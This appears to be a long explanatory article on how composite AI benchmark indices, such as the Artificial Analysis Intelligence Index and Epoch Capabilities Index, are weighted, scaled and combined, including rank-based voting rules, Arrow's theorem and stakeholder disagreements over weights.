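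Two of the tests have a rule that can reduce a task's score to zero. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for completed objectives but zero if the model breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. FrontierCode gives zero to an attempt that fails any blocking check or that a scanner flags for looking up the solution.

These rules penalize a broken guardrail heavily within a task but only lightly in the overall index. A model that completed every objective but broke a guardrail on one task in five would score 80% on AutomationBench-AA and lose one index point, which it could regain by scoring ten points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A buyer who can't tolerate broken guardrails still has to set a separate minimum for guardrail compliance.

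A reader can also use the weights to work out which tests account for the gap between two models. When version 5 came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond to Opus's 68%, which accounts for 3.1 points of the gap, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science to Opus's 59%, which accounts for another 3.75. Two tests that were new or revised in version 5 therefore account for more than half of the gap.

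### What the changes do to comparisons over time

Artificial Analysis has changed the tests and weights several times since it launched version 4.0 in January 2026.

| Version | Month (2026) | Agents / knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Tests with private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |
| 4.1 | June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | about 20% |
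| 4.2 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 5.0 | October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

The categories ended up the same as they began, but the benchmarks in them changed. Humanity's Last Exam was in the science category in version 4.3, while its successor, HLE-Diamond, is in the general category. GDP.pdf moved from general to knowledge work. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed ten components for version 4.1 in June, and 19 weeks later the company had dropped, replaced or revised all of them.

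Scores from different versions of the index are on different scales. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in August and 51 on version 4.3 in September. Its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 58, which would make the newer model look worse if compared with the August figure.

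Small updates to an index can matter near the top of the ranking. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated another test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. On version 5, one point separated first place from second.

The published cost per task isn't comparable across versions either, because it is the average cost of running the index's own tests, which change between versions. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task on version 4.3 and $13.04 on version 5. GPT-6 Astra's cost rose from $3.26 to $6.24. A buyer could mistake these increases for higher prices.

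Re-running old models on the new tests would make their scores comparable with those of newer models, but it takes time and money. On November 2, Raschka checked the 87 models from a gallery of open-weight designs that had pages on the site and found version 5.0 totals for only 15. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress, switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI that month because version 5 covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023. The charts over time in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use the Progress Index instead.

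### The reasons given for the weights

Version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index shifted weight towards agent tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis said it was weighting the index to measure real-world use and prevent gaming. It has also removed tests on which the best models' scores no longer differ much.

These are good reasons for choosing one test over another, but they don't determine particular percentages. Preventing gaming could explain why AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode, which have private tasks, each get 15%, but Terminal-Bench-Science is public and also gets 15%. The company could lower Terminal-Bench-Science's weight to 12% and give the other 3 points to CritPt without contradicting anything it has said. Nobody has to defend equal category weights, but their effect depends on where someone draws the category boundaries.

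Artificial Analysis uses a more explicit rule for its newer single-profession indices. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field, using a list of work activities modelled on O*NET, the US government's occupation database. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal index. Non-hallucination counts for 15% of the legal index, so a 10-point fall in the hallucination rate raises that index by 1.5 points, three times as much as it raises the general index.

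Weighting tasks by how often they come up is sensible if each task matters about equally, but frequency is a poor measure of stakes. A lawyer may look up precedents every day and be misled by an invented one only once, but the harm from that one case could outweigh all the time saved. Weighting by frequency also doesn't fix the range problem, since going from 0% to 100% means much more on a hard test than on an easy one.

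### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI fits its index to results on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Like the Progress Index, it is based on item response theory. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind.

Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty and its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them to the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

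expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

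Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. These circular definitions are workable because a computer estimates all the capability and difficulty scores at once, choosing those that best fit the whole table of results.

An example shows how this puts models on one scale even if they have no test in common. Turning the formula round gives

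capability = difficulty + ln(s / (1 − s)) / slope,

where s is the model's score. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 0.1.

1. An old model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. Its capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark.
2. A newer model takes both. It scores 88% on the easy one, and ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.1 is about 20, so it is 20 points above the old model.
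3. The same model scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above this model and 40 above the old one.
4. A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%. Its capability is 40 points above the old model's.

The method is most vulnerable to errors in the middle model's scores. If some of the easy benchmark's questions had leaked into that model's training data and it scored 95% instead of 88%, step 2 would give about 29 points instead of 20, and the third model's lead over the old one would grow from 40 to 49. The order of the three wouldn't change. Zhu found the same pattern with possibly contaminated benchmarks. With 59 benchmarks and hundreds of models, many models link the benchmarks, so one bad result does less damage, but leaks that affect a whole generation of models don't average out.

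The formula determines only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI has to choose a zero and a unit. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval published for any other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### Cleaning the data and handling missing scores

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI puts the results on a common scale. Its *Included benchmarks* describes the usual correction for guessing and a second correction for benchmarks with a known share of errors, which rescales scores so that the highest achievable score is 1. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, 43% of the problems in tiers 1–3 had errors, so a model could get at most 57%. A raw score of 40% therefore becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

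If Epoch AI has tested a model at several settings, such as low and high thinking effort, it keeps the best score on each benchmark. A model's ECI can therefore combine results from different settings that a user couldn't get from any single one. This is reasonable for measuring the limits of what a model can do, but a buyer who will run it at low effort should expect worse results.

Epoch AI's fit uses whatever results exist, so missing scores need no special treatment, though a model with few scores gets a wider interval. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because a score near 0 or 1 shows only that the benchmark was far too hard or far too easy. The Intelligence Index is a weighted sum, so it can't be calculated for a model with a missing score until somebody fills in a number.

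Ignoring missing scores is safe only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards, but 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on developer-reported scores. A developer that publishes good results and withholds bad ones raises its model's estimate. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so selective reporting probably matters more for models from 2023 and 2024 than for current ones.

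### The choice of benchmarks is still a choice of weights

Nobody sets the ECI's weights, but the benchmarks still have them. From the formula and the way the model treats noise, a benchmark's pull on a model's estimate is roughly proportional to

slope² × s × (1 − s) / noise²,

where s is the expected score and the noise is the typical distance between actual and expected scores. A benchmark on which a model gets 50% pulls about five times as hard as one on which it gets 95%. With equal noise, ARC-AGI pulls about seven times as hard as WeirdML, because (0.21 / 0.08)² = 6.9. A test gets a lot of weight if its results follow the general trend steeply and closely, which is a statistical property and has nothing to do with how useful the tested skill is.

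A model's estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose three benchmarks have equal influence on the estimate and, on their own, would give 140, 140 and 152. The estimate is 144. If the makers of the third benchmark publish it as two separate halves, and each half would also give 152, the estimate rises to 146. The model hasn't changed, but the third benchmark now has half of the total influence instead of a third.

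Splitting a benchmark has this effect only if both halves share the same quirks. If all the noise came from having too few questions, each half would be noisier than the whole and have half the influence, so the estimate would stay at 144. But with 500 questions, that kind of noise is only about two percentage points. Most of the remaining noise probably comes from something lasting, such as a developer having trained its models for that type of task. The statistical model treats the two halves as independent evidence, so it counts the shared quirk twice, which doubles the benchmark's influence and makes the reported interval too narrow.

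The current list includes several pairs of related benchmarks. FrontierMath appears as tiers 1–3 and tier 4, and ARC-AGI and OSWorld (a test of using a computer's screen and mouse) each appear in an older and a newer edition. Epoch AI avoids one kind of double counting by including only the newer result in the fit when a model has results for both versions of a FrontierMath test. The similarity-based weights that Lin and Lin proposed for overlapping benchmarks would address double counting more generally, but they would reintroduce a choice about what counts as similar.

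### More than one dimension

A single capability number works well if models differ mainly in overall strength. Epoch AI's analysis, described earlier, also found that some models are relatively good at agent tasks and others at vision and hard maths. The ECI formula has only one number per model, so it treats this difference as noise. A model that is unusually good at agent tasks will gain a few points whenever Epoch AI adds agent benchmarks and lose them when it adds maths benchmarks.

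Besides its general scale, Epoch AI now fits separate scales for software engineering and maths, which its *Overview* lists, and for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap between open-weight and closed models of 8 points on the general scale, or about four months. On the cybersecurity scale, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was where the closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Someone worried about hacking who looks only at the general scale would think open models were closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than they are.

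These separate scales don't weight the domains against each other, so a company that needs both coding and maths still has to set the weights.

### Safety composites

Building a safety index involves the same choices, but there is less agreement about what to measure. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released on December 1, 2026, is meant to measure how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals.

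The formula matters for a balance like that. A model that refused everything would score 50 out of 100 if the two halves were combined with an equally weighted arithmetic mean, but 0 with a geometric mean.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies instead of models. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave seven companies letter grades in six domains, including current harms, governance and planning for existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster). The letters become numbers on the American school scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, and a company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

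Because the overall grade is an average, a good grade for governance can offset a bad one for existential safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, although no company got more than a D for existential safety. Raising that D to an A would add three points in that domain and 0.5 to the overall grade, the same as raising three other domains by one letter each. The existential safety grade is therefore more useful than the overall grade to readers who think that domain matters more than the others.

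### What one point means

Within a version of the Intelligence Index, one point always equals the same gain on a given test, such as four more CritPt problems solved, ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or 133 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. But a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Half of the index comes from four coding and science tests with only 40 to 132 tasks each. A different selection of similar tasks could easily move the index score of a model that gets about 50% on each of these tests by up to 1.5 points. When two models are tested on the same tasks, some of this variation affects both in the same way, so the gap between them is usually less uncertain than this suggests.

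Effort settings can matter far more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. A buyer comparing two models that are three points apart should first check that both scores come from an effort level they would pay for.

One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. How much it raises a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how close the model's ECI is to the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are close, one point adds a quarter of the benchmark's slope, which is about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists at 174, would gain practically nothing on ARC-AGI from another point because its expected score there is already above 99%.

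Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the uncertainty here is also larger than one point. The same analysis finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. That comparison assumes one point represents the same amount of progress at 125 as at 150, which can't be established by showing that the index ranks models well.

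Index points are easier to understand when converted to time. If 8 ECI points correspond to about four months, one point is about two weeks. On the Progress Index, Raschka found Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, so one point there is about three days. A three-point gap is therefore about six weeks on the ECI and about nine days on the Progress Index.

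One point on the Future of Life Institute's scale equals one letter grade. A company can raise its overall score by one point by improving one letter in all six domains, or by going from an F to an A in one domain and from a D to a B in another.

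## Combining rankings instead of scores

Every method so far needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the winner. In the earlier example, A and C switched places when the zero point for cost moved past $3. Evaluators can avoid this by ranking the models on each metric, ignoring the size of the differences, and combining the rankings as votes under a voting rule. This needs no anchors or curves, because A is the most expensive of the three models on any cost scale.

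In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) call a benchmark ordinal if it combines rankings and cardinal if it averages scores. A well-known ordinal benchmark is Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, which tests models on many tasks and metrics. It went into maintenance mode in June 2026, so its results describe older models. In this section the voters are metrics or tasks, but the same voting rules can combine people's opinions, as in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026).

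### Majority, Borda and mean win rate

Three rules are common:

- Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. The model that is better on more of the metrics wins.
- The Borda count gives points for places. With n models, first place on a metric earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place 0.
- The mean win rate is the average share of rival models that a model beats, taken over all metrics.

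On task success, A comes first, B second and C third. On safety and cost, the order is C, B, A.

| Model | Borda points (tasks, safety, cost) | Mean win rate | Majority result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | loses to B and C |
| B | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | beats A |
| C | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | beats A and B |

The Borda count and the mean win rate always give the same order when there are no ties or missing results. A model in place k of n on a metric beats n − k others and earns n − k points, so its Borda total equals its total number of wins. The mean win rate divides that total by the number of metrics times the number of rivals, here 3 × 2 = 6, which is the same for every model. If models tie or some results are missing, the two rules can disagree because the wins and the divisors depend on how the evaluators count them.

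Voting doesn't remove the need for weights. Giving each metric one vote weights them all equally, and adding a second metric for the same quality gives that quality a second vote. If the evaluators add two more tests of task success and the models rank in the same order on both, A beats B and C by three votes to two.

### A cycle in real results

Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking at all. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are the results of three models on Formal Logic:

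| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 bytes |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other, so none of them is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The earlier example of the three drinks has the same kind of circle, but here the order on each single metric is consistent. The Borda count gives no winner either, because every model has one first, one second and one third place and so gets 3 points.

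The choice looks much easier with the raw numbers. Qwen1.5 is more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, whose only advantage is that its answers are one byte shorter. A buyer who doesn't care about one byte can drop GPT-3.5 and decide whether 16 points of accuracy are worth an extra 0.17 seconds. The voting rule can't take this into account because it counts the difference in length as much as the difference in accuracy.

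Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This sounds worse than it is, because they counted a subject if it had even one cycle, and they searched many combinations. They checked all 20 sets of three metrics that can be chosen from six, and for each set they checked the possible sets of three models, of which there can be more than 1,500.

Cycles are much rarer in any one comparison. In a separate test with different metrics, mostly versions of accuracy, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 98% of cases with three models and three metrics. Random rankings would do so 94% of the time, because only 12 of the 216 possible combinations form a cycle. With nine models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random rankings. Cycles are therefore a bigger problem for a long public leaderboard than for a buyer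 with a shortlist of three.

### How a third model changes the order

The Borda count and the mean win rate never produce cycles, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. B beats model D from the earlier example on all three metrics, while C beats D only on safety and cost. Adding D gives B three more points and C two, so B and C tie at 6. Adding another model like D puts B ahead of C, although neither model's own results have changed.

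With min-max scaling, D changed the ranking because its price was extreme. Here the result would be the same if D cost $2.01, because the order of B and C depends on how many models rank between them on each metric. Majority voting avoids this problem, because C beats B by two votes to one whatever other models are on the list.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often adding a model to HELM changes the order of the others. For each MMLU subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 switched order. On High School World History, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped a place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude fell from third overall to fifth, behind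 Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

The Borda count depends on how many models rank between two others, which is a poor measure of the gap between their scores because it also depends on how many similar models developers have submitted. The count can be defended on the grounds that two models are probably further apart on accuracy if ten others separate them than if they are neighbours. But anyone with access to the scores can look up the gap directly.

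### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every voting rule has some defect of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions. Applied to models and metrics, they are:

1. Any results: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Ordering: it always produces one ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
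3. Unanimity: if one model is better than another on every metric, it ranks higher overall.
4. No dictator: no single metric always decides the order of two models that differ on it.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on which of the two is better on each metric.

With at least three models and two metrics, no method that uses only the rankings can satisfy all five. Each method has to give something up:

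| Method | Condition it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | ordering | the cycle on Formal Logic |
| Borda count, mean win rate | independence | D brings B level with C |
| Strict priority for safety | no dictator | safety decides whenever two models differ on it |
| Pareto dominance | ordering | A, B and C stay unranked |

Arrow's version of independence keeps the list of candidates fixed and changes how voters rank candidates other than the two being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his example, a candidate who dies after the vote, seems to be a different situation, since the death removes a candidate from the list. Zhang and Hardt restate the condition for lists of models that can grow, which is the version that matters for a leaderboard.

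Some of the conditions are also less compelling for metrics than for people. A dictator is objectionable in an election because the other voters deserve a say. But a buyer who cares about safety above everything else is not unfair to accuracy or cost in letting safety determine the ranking. The only objection to a dictator here is the practical one already raised against strict priorities.

### What the sizes of differences add

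Arrow's theorem covers only methods that start from rankings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores with fixed anchors. Such a sum always gives a ranking, respects unanimity, can let every metric count, and orders two models by their own scores alone. It can do this because it uses how far apart the models' scores are, which rankings leave out.

Arrow excluded this information on purpose. He thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's, since nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that rankings alone don't provide enough information for good social choices.

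Arrow's objection has much less force when one buyer weighs several metrics. The buyer can say how many dollars a point of safety is worth, whereas Arrow thought the equivalent comparison between people was impossible. Someone does have to make the comparison, because Sen proved that knowing the sizes of differences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless they can be compared across voters, which here are the metrics. Min-max scaling, for example, uses sizes but takes its exchange rates from the list of models, so it loses independence too.

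Rankings are a reasonable choice when the sizes of the differences between scores mean little, for example if experts can say which of two models explains itself better but not by how much. If the metrics are in dollars and seconds and the buyer knows what those are worth, rankings are a poor choice.

### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem says that a problem must be possible somewhere, but not how often it occurs. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They calculated two quantities for each:

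- Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. It is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders are unrelated.
- Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after a change that ought to be irrelevant. One measure of it is the share of pairs of models that switch order.

For ordinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change was adding models. They started with the top fifth of the leaderboard and used an algorithm to choose which of the remaining models to add to disturb the order as much as possible. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which moves all the models' scores on that task closer together but keeps their order. They again used the algorithm to find the most disruptive combination.

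More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured as the share of switched pairs, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models rank in much the same order, had a diversity of 0.13, and at most 12% of its pairs switched. The first Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed maths, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could switch.

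Replacing some of a task's answers with random ones multiplies every score difference on that task by the same factor, which has the same effect on a cardinal ranking as lowering the task's weight. The experiment therefore measures how much the ranking depends on the weights when one task can have a hundred or more times the weight of another. The cardinal result is unsurprising because weights matter more when tasks disagree, as the earlier comparison of equal and unequal weights also showed.

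The change also may not be irrelevant, since a buyer who values each point of accuracy would want the ranking to change if the gaps on a task shrank. But the Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking was sensitive even to much milder changes. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, so that no task could have more than twice the weight of another, 13% of model pairs could still switch order and one model could move through 45% of the list.

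For ordinal benchmarks the change really is irrelevant, yet in more than half of them a model could move by at least half the length of the list. That figure needs some care because seven of the eleven come from a benchmark of image generators with only 26 models. The top fifth of 26 is about five models, so a move of two places already counts as half the list.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that a benchmark is good because, as Zhang and Hardt point out, copying one task many times gives perfect stability. An evaluator who wants to cover several different qualities has to accept a ranking that depends on the choice of weights or of which models to list.

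### When majority voting works

Gordienko and colleagues respond to the impossibility result by dropping the first of Arrow's conditions, that a method must handle every conceivable combination of rankings. A benchmark only has to handle the combinations that occur, and real metrics follow patterns. For instance, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower.

The best-known helpful pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a single line so that, on every metric, models rank lower and lower as you move away from the top-ranked model in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles if the number of rankings is odd.

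With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last, because that model can go in the middle of the line. In a cycle, each model comes last once, so no arrangement works. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, therefore describes Condorcet's example as not single-peaked. Among the invented models, B never comes last, so the line runs A, B, C, and majority voting ranks them C, B, A without a cycle.

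HELM's results on the MMLU subject Human Aging are single-peaked too:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 s | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 s | 1.000 bytes |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2% | 0.380 s | 1.013 bytes |

A different model is best on each metric, but GPT-4-0613 never comes last. It ranks above each of the other two models on two of the three metrics, so it wins, and GPT-3.5 comes second.

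This ranking is consistent but not obviously sensible. GPT-3.5 places above GPT-4-1106-Preview, despite being nine points less accurate, because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are on average about 1/74 of a byte shorter. Single-peakedness guarantees that the votes combine into a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that they deserve equal weight.

To see how common the pattern is, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which gives 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The share depended heavily on the metrics:

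| Metrics in the set | Settings | Single-peaked on every subject |
|---|---|---|
| Only versions of accuracy | 415 | 411 (99%) |
| At least one of time and length | 3,071 | 1,015 (33%) |

The condition therefore holds most reliably when the metrics nearly always agree, as four versions of accuracy do, and a voting rule is hardly needed. It also holds less often when more models are ranked. With three metrics, 93% of the rankings of three models on single subjects were single-peaked, but only 23% of the rankings of nine models were.

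Gordienko and colleagues also tested two other patterns. In one, every group of models splits into two parts, with one part entirely above the other on each metric, though which part is on top can vary between metrics. In the other, any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models. At least one of the three patterns held on every subject in 46% of settings.

Majority voting often works without any of them. With one accuracy metric plus time and length, 40% of the rankings on single subjects were single-peaked, but 81% gave a consistent majority ranking. The evaluator can check whether a consistent majority ranking exists. If it doesn't, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If there isn't one, the evaluator should take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from that group based on the application's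 needs.

They tried this on OpenML, with seven standard machine-learning methods, 80 datasets and three metrics (accuracy, training time and running time). Only four datasets fitted any of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent ranking, and on another 21 one method beat all the rest. On 18 of the remaining 19, the procedure gave a shortlist of fewer than seven methods. On Formal Logic it returns all three models, so the buyer still has to decide how much accuracy is worth.

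This works well for someone choosing from a fixed list. It works less well for a public leaderboard, because adding a model can create a cycle where there was previously a clear ranking. The new model doesn't change which of two older models beats the other, but it can leave the leaderboard with no model in first place.

### Eight rules on the same leaderboards

Evaluators who combine rankings by voting still have to choose a voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight and illustrates them with four models on five tasks. The five tasks might, for example, rank models W, X, Y and Z in the orders WXYZ, WYZX, XZYW, YXZW and ZXYW.

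| Rule | What it rewards | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | W |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | W and X tie |
| Borda | n − 1 points for first place, n − 2 for second and so on | X |
| Baldwin | surviving as the lowest Borda score drops out each round | X |
| Condorcet | beating every other model by majority | X |
| Copeland | most majority wins minus losses | X |
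| Minimax | the smallest worst defeat | X |
| Threshold | fewest last places | Y |

W wins under plurality even though it comes last on three of the five tasks. Y wins under the threshold rule because it never comes last, though it comes first only once. Plurality suits a buyer who can use a different model for each task and wants specialists, while the threshold rule suits one who mainly wants to avoid bad results.

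Rofin and colleagues applied several of the rules to GLUE, with 30 entries, and SuperGLUE, with 22. On GLUE, the entry with the best average stayed first under all five rules they used for the full ranking, but the human baseline rose from 15th to second under plurality and Dowdall. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline rose from fourth to first under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall. People were best on several tasks, and these rules reward that more than averaging does. The claim, common at the time, that models had overtaken people on these tests therefore depended partly on averaging.

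Some of the rules are bad at ranking a whole list, though. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE entries tied with others, and minimax left 21, because most entries never come first on any task. Rofin and colleagues also measured how often each rule broke independence. They started with two random entries, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. On GLUE this happened about nine times per run for Dowdall, eight for Borda, five for plurality and three for minimax and Copeland. It never happened with an average of the scores. But the mean win rate was the hardest of four rules to game by training on test data, according to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*.

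Rofin and colleagues also ranked seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DeBERTa had the best average performance. A plain Borda count favoured small, fast models, largely because each task had four efficiency metrics (power, running time, GPU use and estimated carbon emissions), which gave efficiency the most votes. DistilBERT came first when they gave performance a weight of 0.4 and efficiency and fairness 0.3 each. ALBERT came first when they kept those weights but ranked the models within each group of metrics before combining the three rankings. Using rankings meant they didn't have to choose scales, but the result still depended on how they grouped the metrics and how much weight they gave each group.

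## When stakeholders want different weights

So far, one buyer or evaluator has set the weights. But a score often has several stakeholders, meaning people or groups who use it or are affected by decisions based on it, and they may want different weights. Suppose a company wants to buy one of the three invented models and a regulator must approve the purchase. Both use fixed anchors of 0% and 100% for success and safety, and $4 and $0 for cost.

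| | Weights (success, safety, cost) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's score | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.659 | 0.593 |
| Regulator's score | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.633 | 0.798 |
| Score with averaged weights | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.620 | 0.646 | 0.695 |
| Lower of the two parties' scores | – | 0.510 | 0.633 | 0.593 |

The buyer ranks A first, then B, then C, and the regulator ranks them in reverse. C comes first if they average their weights, but B comes first if they maximise the worse-off party's score, even though it is neither party's first choice. Before the parties argue about which rule is fairer, they should find out why their weights differ.

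### Values, facts and uses

The buyer's weights make one point of safety worth a sixth of a point of success. The regulator's weights make it worth 3.5 points, 21 times as much. Part of that gap may be a disagreement about facts. If the regulator expects each lost point of safety to cause seven times as many harmful incidents as the buyer expects, their forecasts explain a factor of seven, and their values explain the remaining factor of three.

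Evidence, such as incident records from models with different safety results, can settle the disagreement about forecasts. Averaging the weights would give a wrong forecast half the influence. It therefore helps to ask each party two questions: how much harm they expect from a lower safety result, and how bad that harm would be.

The parties may also have different uses in mind. The buyer may be thinking of an internal coding tool, while the regulator is thinking of a public chatbot. Each might accept the other's weights for the other's use, in which case they can keep two separate scores and don't need to compromise.

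If stakeholders agree on the forecasts and on what the score will be used for but still want different weights, they disagree about values. More data won't resolve that, so they need a rule or procedure for deciding.

### Different rankings for different uses

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the intended use can matter. It analyses 135,634 votes from LMArena (now called Arena), a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The votes covered 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development, so programming has a weight of roughly 30% in the overall ranking, although nobody chose that figure.

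They sorted the prompts into 53 topics and compared how models ranked on each topic with how they ranked overall. The correlation was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in maths. Rankings on single topics rest on fewer votes, so chance explains some of these differences, but MiniMax-M1 won 138 maths comparisons and lost 30, a margin too large to be chance.

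Changing topic weights doesn't change what the votes measure. When one answer to a maths problem was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters named a winner for 79% of them. A tutoring company that needs correct answers should therefore use a different metric for maths, whatever weight it gives the topic.

Jung and colleagues also built a tool that lets users select topics, double the weight of some, and see the new ranking. They tested it with ten people who had experience with AI. Each had to choose one of ten models for a scenario during a 45-minute session that included a tutorial and interviews. Participants removed irrelevant subtopics and read example prompts, and one dismissed a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes.

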